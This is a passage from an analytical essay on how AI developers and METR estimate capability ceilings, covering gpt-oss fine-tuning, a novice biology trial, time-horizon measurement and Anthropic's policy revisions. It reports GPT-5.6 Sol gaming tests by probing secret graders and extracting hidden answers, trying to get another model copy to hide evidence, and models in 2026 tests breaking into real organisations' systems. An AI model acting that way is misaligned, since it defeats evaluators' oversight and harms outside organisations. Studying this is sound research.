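OpenAI made its precautionary classification two months later, for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer. Under the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it meaningfully improves a novice's ability to create known biological threats. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) records that OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. At the product's release, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice that much, but had chosen to be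 cautious.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework treats the capability found in one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. Barnett and Thiergart had argued much the same about tests in general. But OpenAI must still count low scores as some evidence of a ceiling, because otherwise it would have to treat every model as High. It judged o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, to be below High in both biology and hacking, so its staff had to decide that the gap between the model's measured capability and the High threshold was large enough.

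### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for the worst case

That judgment about o3 soon mattered for another release. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, a pair of language models that anyone could download. Since OpenAI could not add precautions after the release, it had to estimate in advance what a skilled attacker could do with them.

Wallace, Watkins and their colleagues at OpenAI tested the larger of the two gpt-oss models by fine-tuning it as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, a good reinforcement learning system, specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, who could do a lot of extra training but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They were therefore testing a claim about the most the model could do after fine-tuning within a stated budget.

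The researchers first rewarded the model for answering requests it had been trained to refuse. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to almost zero, with no loss of general ability. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and in hacking, using a command line and 264 competition exercises. They compared these versions with o3 and with the best open-weight models from other companies.

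| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | A slight gain on professional-level exercises, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the rest; about equal on outside tests | Worse on every test |
| Compared with people | Below experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | No human scores, but the researchers expected a professional to solve most of the exercises |

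None of the models completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues tried other ways of improving the hacking version, including training it on a stronger model's successful attempts and having it choose the best of several next steps, but none added more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated that by repeated attempts alone, the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level ones.

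According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI then released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues thought it might add a little to the biological abilities of open-weight models but did not significantly advance them.

This test was far more demanding than the ones Anthropic had apologised for a year earlier. But a result of "worse than o3" is reassuring only if OpenAI was right to place o3 below its High capability threshold.

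### The European code

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models should use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. These methods should minimise under-elicitation and sandbagging, and match what the relevant attackers could do. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they should include a safety margin to allow for under-elicitation, improvements to the model after testing, and safeguards that fail.

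The code requires each developer to choose a margin size appropriate to the risk and justify it, much as Anthropic has to with its headroom. Signing the code is voluntary, but since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Under the Act, the European Commission could begin enforcing these duties with fines in August 2026. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while other companies have to show it another way.

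### A trial with 153 novices

Both precautionary classifications concerned whether a model gives a novice real help with dangerous biology. Test scores are indirect evidence of this, because the novice has to understand the advice and carry it out by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured the help directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

Researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to work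 out for themselves which methods and materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group anyone was in.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without them (6.6%), so the models did not appear to help.

With only nine successes, however, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have cut people's chances of success by three quarters or multiplied them by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks were much harder than expected. They calculated afterwards that if the models had doubled the odds of success, from about 7% of participants to 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. A 90% chance would have required about 430 people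 in each group, nearly six times as many as took part.

The other measurements mostly favoured the group with language models, which had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing human cells, where 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, about six days sooner than the 55.3% who succeeded without them. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and more people with language models than without them reached each step but one.

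Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together. They estimated that language models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this sort by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that language models help at all was about 86%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

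Anthropic or OpenAI could not have used this trial to show that its model was below the threshold, because the interval includes an effect that many people would call meaningful help. The trial could not have shown that a model was above the threshold either, because the interval also includes no effect and some harm. It does make very large effects unlikely. Language models of mid-2025, used in this way, probably do not make novices five times as successful at a typical laboratory task.

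This result applies only to models used the way the participants used them. Participants had four hours of training in how to use language models, and 40% of those who had the models never gave them a picture. When participants had to choose materials for assembling DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and ingredients, and novices had little chance of noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined attacker could practise for longer or use a better scaffold, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

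The study could also overstate the risk, because the laboratory was already equipped, the participants did not have to obtain anything illegally, and some tasks were simpler than the real ones. Someone who completed all of them would still be some way from producing a weapon.

### When "cannot rule out" is a reason to act

If a trial of this size cannot settle the matter, a company might keep saying indefinitely that it "cannot rule out" a danger. One objection is therefore that a precautionary classification is unfalsifiable. Anthropic's position on Opus 4 seems to fit this description, since the safeguards stayed on after months of further work had produced no compelling evidence either way.

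"We cannot rule it out" is a claim about evidence, and it becomes false once there is enough evidence to rule the danger out. It is unfalsifiable in practice only if nobody has said how much evidence would be enough. A company could state before a trial that it will drop the classification if the upper end of the 95% interval is below, for example, 1.5x. The trial by Hong and colleagues would not have met that threshold, because its upper end was 2.62, but a trial with several thousand people might. Anthropic's policies from 2.0 to 2.2 set no such threshold. They required "strong evidence" and left the judgment to two executives.

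The other objection is that precaution takes a lot of work. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written inside Anthropic, gives the best account of this, describing how the level 3 safeguards involved many parts of the company. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and decided who could have an exemption. The author is unsure whether protecting against this one kind of misuse deserved so much effort. The focus on stolen weights may also have distracted the company from many small improvements to its general security.

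Moving the burden of proof was supposed to make evaluators more careful about claiming that a model lacks an ability, but it also gives them a strong reason to claim this when failing to show it would be ruinous. Under the old policy, a model that reached the next thresholds would have needed protection against attacks by states. The author saw no realistic way to achieve that within about two years except by pausing development or slowing it drastically, so declaring that a model had crossed the line could have been extremely damaging to the company. The author felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, though the author does not think that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

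The case for adding safeguards without proof that they are needed is that waiting for proof can allow great harm. Suppose a company thinks there is a 2% chance that its model has passed the threshold. Safeguards are worthwhile if the harm they would prevent in that case is more than 50 times their cost. A set of classifiers that guards against a biological attack that could kill thousands of people easily meets this condition. But the calculation requires an estimate of the probability, and "cannot rule out" does not include one. A company might also be unable to rule out a one-in-a-billion chance, which would not justify the same spending.

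The post's author believes that Anthropic's models became much harder to jailbreak for weapons advice than they would have been without the policy, because a public commitment made many busy teams work towards the same goal. The author concludes that such commitments work best when the goal is ambitious but achievable. Level 3 protection against jailbreaks met that description, while protecting weights from the most capable states did not.

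A pause is much harder to justify on the same grounds. The author describes a potentially vast grey zone in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot convince anyone else that it is high. A company that stopped work alone there would probably seem to be raising a false alarm, and its competitors would continue. Some people want rigid commitments because they expect companies to find excuses when the time comes. The author thinks this worry is partly fair, but that rigid promises made years in advance can also bind a company to the wrong precautions.

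Anthropic adopted the author's view in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The company turned its list of required safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. The author expects these reports to be more honest because Anthropic is no longer committed to pausing if it fails to show that a model is safe.

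## Ceilings after models outgrew the tests, 2026

The evidence for a capability ceiling comes from tasks that a model fails, and by 2026 evaluators were running short of such tasks. Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests the company could run quickly. METR had so few software tasks hard enough for the best models that it could no longer measure the limits of their abilities. Developers still had to decide whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, so they relied more on other evidence, and the exact wording of each threshold mattered more.

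### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known measure of ability is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model would complete half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR usually pays skilled engineers to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then makes several attempts at each task, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR (2026) fits this curve to the results:

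**p = σ(β(log h − log t))**

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the model's time horizon. A larger β means success falls faster as tasks get longer. The function σ converts any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero, so the model succeeds half the time when t equals h.

Suppose the 50% horizon, h, is two hours and β is 1, using natural logarithms. The model then succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 20% of eight-hour tasks and 10% of 18-hour tasks. So it can complete some tasks that take a full working day, and an attacker who needs only one success in ten could use it on tasks of up to 18 hours, nine times the 50% horizon.

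The curve also hides large differences between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do substantially worse when people grade their work as a whole.

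### "At least 16 hours"

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, partly to improve its estimates for the strongest models. By May, METR could say only that the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", and it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

Suppose the longest tasks in a collection take 16 hours and a model passes 90% of them. The evaluator has to extend the curve beyond the data to find the 50% horizon, which is about 69 hours if β is 1.5, 144 hours if β is 1, and 369 hours if β is 0.7. Failures on shorter tasks would help estimate β, but a model this capable has few of them. Better elicitation, such as the larger token budgets that raised scores on AISI's hacking tests, makes the problem worse because it removes some of the remaining failures.

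"At least 16 hours" is a sound claim about what Mythos Preview can do, but it sets no upper limit, which a developer needs in order to show that a model falls short of a threshold.

The obvious remedy is longer tasks. A forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argued that METR would need tasks of between 16 hours and five days, and asked why it had added so few. Cost is probably one reason. If three people each spend 40 hours on a task to establish how long it takes, METR pays for 120 hours of skilled work to add one data point, and more if some of them fail. METR also usually needs at least one to two weeks to test each model, making roughly 1,000 runs and checking suspicious ones by hand. In early September it still had not published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

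### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated, which METR defined as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same simple scaffold.

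The time horizon depended mainly on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling about every four months, and at that rate a 24-fold increase takes about a year and a half.

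METR's usual rule of counting cheating runs as failures makes sense for ranking models, since a customer who asks for working software has no use for an answer obtained by cheating. For estimating a ceiling, a cheating run is more like a refusal, because the model didn't attempt the task as set and so showed little about whether it could have done it. The conditional account of ability would therefore discard these runs. But discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks and raised the upper end of the interval to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting the runs as successes would be the cautious choice, and METR's 2024 guidelines allowed this for refusals, but the result is far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

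METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Even the choice of scoring rule would not settle the matter, because METR can rescore only the cheating it detects. It also thinks that the prompt and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so another team could get a different horizon from the same weights under the same rule. (Some of the cheating is itself evidence of ability. A model that extracts hidden source code has shown that it can do that, whatever it shows about the original task.)

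METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Seven months earlier, when METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models, it had a measured horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with the upper end of the interval under six hours. For Sol, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which led it to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

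This is a ceiling by comparison, like OpenAI's for gpt-oss, so it too depends on the best existing models being well below the threshold. The trend is weaker evidence, because it would have predicted an ordinary result even for an unusually capable model. A crude measurement is enough if the threshold is very far away, but 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, so even the distance depends on how METR scores the cheating.

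Sol's bad behaviour also reassured METR somewhat. OpenAI's monitoring had caught fairly open cheating and concealment, and the company had reported it, so METR thought OpenAI would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as seeking power. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. However, monitoring that catches clumsy cheating may miss careful cheating, and the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR concluded that testing before release could not settle this without deep access to the company's internal systems. Its review was also not fully independent, because OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, though METR said it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

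### Longer tasks and harder judgments

METR published new results on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. METR had added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

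The update also included tasks that require judgment, and METR again found failures. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

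These failures could support a ceiling on automated research, since a system that can't choose a worthwhile experiment would probably need people to direct it. But a better prompt, examples of good evaluations or fine-tuning might help it choose better. Retesting would be slow, because researchers have to read every proposal, and they may disagree about which ones are useful.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's older charts greatly overstated what AI can do. He says that tests with automatic scoring favour clear-cut tasks, and that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter time horizons on real research. This is a serious objection to using the charts to forecast how soon AI will automate research, but it is weaker evidence for a ceiling, because records of everyday use show only what employees got from the models with the methods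 they happened to use.

### From High to Critical in seven months

In its February 2026 *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI treated the model as High for hacking as a precaution, much as it had treated ChatGPT agent in biology the year before. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, the next level up. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at that level.

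OpenAI took 25 days to go from a statement about the evidence in August to one about the model in September, whereas Anthropic's doubts about Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons had lasted more than nine months. Much of the difference is probably due to the subject, since a computer can check within seconds whether an attack has worked, but a laboratory trial takes months. Anthropic (2026) complained that more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

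A developer that says a model has reached a threshold no longer has to worry that its tests missed something. Astra is a newer model than GPT-5.3-Codex and has different weights, so its rating doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to place GPT-5.3-Codex below Critical.

### Helping a weapons team or replacing its expert

Anthropic continued to claim a ceiling in biology. In 2026 it judged that its models had not crossed its threshold for *novel* chemical or biological weapons, which is higher than the threshold for helping novices with known ones. It changed the wording of this threshold twice in just over a year:

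| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.3, May 2026, unchanged in 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Weapons programmes of moderately resourced states | Attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities |
| What the model must do | Substantially improve their ability to develop weapons | Significantly help them make or obtain weapons and use them | Take the place of scarce experts, of whom there might be a few hundred in the world |
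| Harm | Not specified | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The 2025 threshold had also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic says in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it revised the threshold in May to better match the threat it was worried about.

Two weeks after that revision, Anthropic reported in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed the threshold. Under the February wording, significant help to a capable team would have met one of the two main conditions, leaving open whether the resulting weapon could do far more damage than COVID-19. The May wording requires the model to do work for which the team would otherwise have to recruit a world-leading specialist, so the judgment about Mythos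 5 depends heavily on the difference between helping an expert and replacing one.

The revision also made the threshold easier to reach in one case. A model that replaced the specialist in a project to make something as harmful as COVID-19, but no worse, would cross the May threshold but not the February one. Because the wording changed in May, "not crossed" in June is a different claim from "not crossed" in February. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed the wording to get a particular result.

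Failed tests can support only part of such a claim. The threshold covers designing an agent, checking that it works and spreading it, and nobody can safely test that whole process. An evaluator has to use smaller tasks, then judge which of them only a top specialist could do and whether a team of recent graduates could do the rest. The evaluator also has to estimate what the team could have done with the best AI models of 2023, which Anthropic gives as an example of a baseline. A fixed date is sensible because otherwise each new model would look like a small improvement on the last. But experts could reasonably disagree about each of these judgments, which don't come with confidence intervals.

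Anthropic also plans a less demanding response than before if a model crosses this threshold. In 2025 it expected to need level 4 safeguards. It now plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing level 3 ones to a wider range of uses, and to share what it learns about the most worrying threats with policymakers. This reduces the pressure to find that a model falls short, but it also means less protection if a model has crossed the threshold.

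### What versions 3.0 to 3.4 left out

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, and set out how to do so. Versions 3.0 to 3.4 have broader requirements. For each threshold, Anthropic describes a "strong argument" that a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk. Its regular Risk Reports cover the models' abilities and tendencies, the safeguards and the likely attackers together, and must explain why the benefits justify the risk.

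| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| When to reassess | After a 4x increase in effective compute or six months of progress in elicitation | Every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models |
| How hard to try | Give researchers enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers, and test without safety training | Put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk |
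| Allowance for later improvement | Headroom for theft and fine-tuning, and an informal forecast of later scores | None specified |
| When the evidence is unclear | Act as though the model has crossed the threshold | No general rule |

In version 3.4, the words "elicitation", "buffer" and "effective compute" appear only in the record of past changes. The main text sets no standard for how thoroughly evaluators must search for a model's abilities. Evaluators may well still fine-tune models and remove refusals, and a Risk Report must present the evidence about each model's abilities. But an outsider can no longer compare a report with the policy and show that a required step is missing.

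Some of these changes came before version 3.0. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also dropped the 6x margin, explaining that the science was not mature enough to determine how large a margin should be. The newer versions removed the general requirements that had replaced the fixed tests and the margin.

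One advantage of the new schedule is that Anthropic must re-examine old models at least every six months, because each Risk Report covers every model it offers to the public. But version 2.2 counted progress in elicitation as a reason to retest a model, while version 3.4 does not require trying new methods on old weights. If somebody publishes a scaffold that greatly improves an existing model, the next Risk Report could repeat the old test results. The extra analyses would not prevent this, because Anthropic must produce them only when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks.

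Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models were in a "zone of ambiguity", where tests could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high, which made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act. Second, government action had been slow. Third, the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had described security against the most capable state operations as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

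Evaluators have good reason to judge overall risk. A model that could help a terrorist is not very dangerous if nobody can get past its safeguards or steal its weights, so a narrow gap below a capability threshold might matter less than a weak filter. Anthropic also expects arguments from inability to become less important over time. For sabotage by a model inside a company, it says an early safety argument might rely heavily on what the model cannot do, while later ones would also need monitoring, restricted access and evidence about the model's tendencies.

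The main objection is that "strong argument" has no agreed meaning and Anthropic itself decides whether its own argument is strong. The company concedes part of this in the policy, warning that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Its long-term answer is for third parties to judge the arguments of all leading developers.

For now, Anthropic has to get an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated AI research, and the published version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is past that threshold, but any of several of its governing bodies can declare a report too heavily redacted. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, has also been able to request a review and has had to approve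 the reviewers.

### Twice the speed of progress

The ceiling for automated AI research is no longer based on failed tests. In version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI could dramatically speed up progress.

The second route requires Anthropic to observe or expect twice the rate of progress it would otherwise see. The rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must be plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a 9x improvement in effective scale, a doubled year brings 81x.

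METR spent August to October at Anthropic, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's report of 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the figure was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very unsure of this number.

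Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described this as her own reading of the report and the policy, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The blogger thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and finds the result unsurprising. But the policy compares progress with the fastest earlier period, and METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. On the other hand, further automation could speed up progress even more.

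Both intervals include 2, so this evidence alone can't show whether progress has doubled. Version 2.2 would have required stronger safeguards given evidence this uncertain. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic "determines" that one of the two conditions holds, which leaves the decision to the company's judgment.

Outsiders cannot easily check that judgment. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and METR said Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, particularly for anyone who wants AI progress to slow down, but removing the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's word more than METR thinks is ideal.

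### When the test is dangerous

Thorough elicitation also carries risks. To find out how well a model can hack, evaluators reduce its refusals, give it tools and let it work for a long time without supervision. In 2026, such tests contributed to incidents in which models broke into real organisations' systems. Developers then restricted some testing. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused evaluations that let its most capable models use tools, along with other work on those models.

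Restrictions like these can weaken later ceilings because they apply to evaluators but not to attackers. A ceiling holds only if v + m ≥ a, where v is the evaluators' best score, m is the safety margin and a is the best score an attacker could reach. Suppose a team would score 40 with its usual methods but only 30 under the new restrictions. The attacker's best score hasn't changed, so the margin has to grow by 10 points to support the same claim. If the margin stays the same, the model looks safer only because the evaluators were restricted.

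How much a restriction matters depends on what it removes. Moving a test to a sealed network may weaken the evidence only a little if the network contains realistic targets. It could even improve the evidence, since the model can't find the answers online. But a model may recognise a sealed network as a test more easily, and the test can't show how well the model would use live websites and services. Keeping the model's refusals switched on would weaken the evidence more, because a refusal reveals almost nothing about ability.

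Stopping outside teams also means losing any methods they might have found that the developer's staff missed. These teams depend heavily on the developer for access. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a version of the model that it called "railfree", the model's raw reasoning, and instructions for setting up OpenAI's own scaffold.

The restrictions do the least harm when a developer no longer claims a ceiling. OpenAI already treats Astra as Critical in hacking, so it doesn't need a dangerous test to justify strong safeguards for that model. The restrictions do the most harm when a model seems to fall just short of a threshold, because a slightly better method could change the decision. Before running a dangerous test, a developer could ask whether any result would change how it releases the model. If it would apply the strongest safeguards regardless of the result, it can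 avoid the risk of the test by treating the model as having crossed the threshold.
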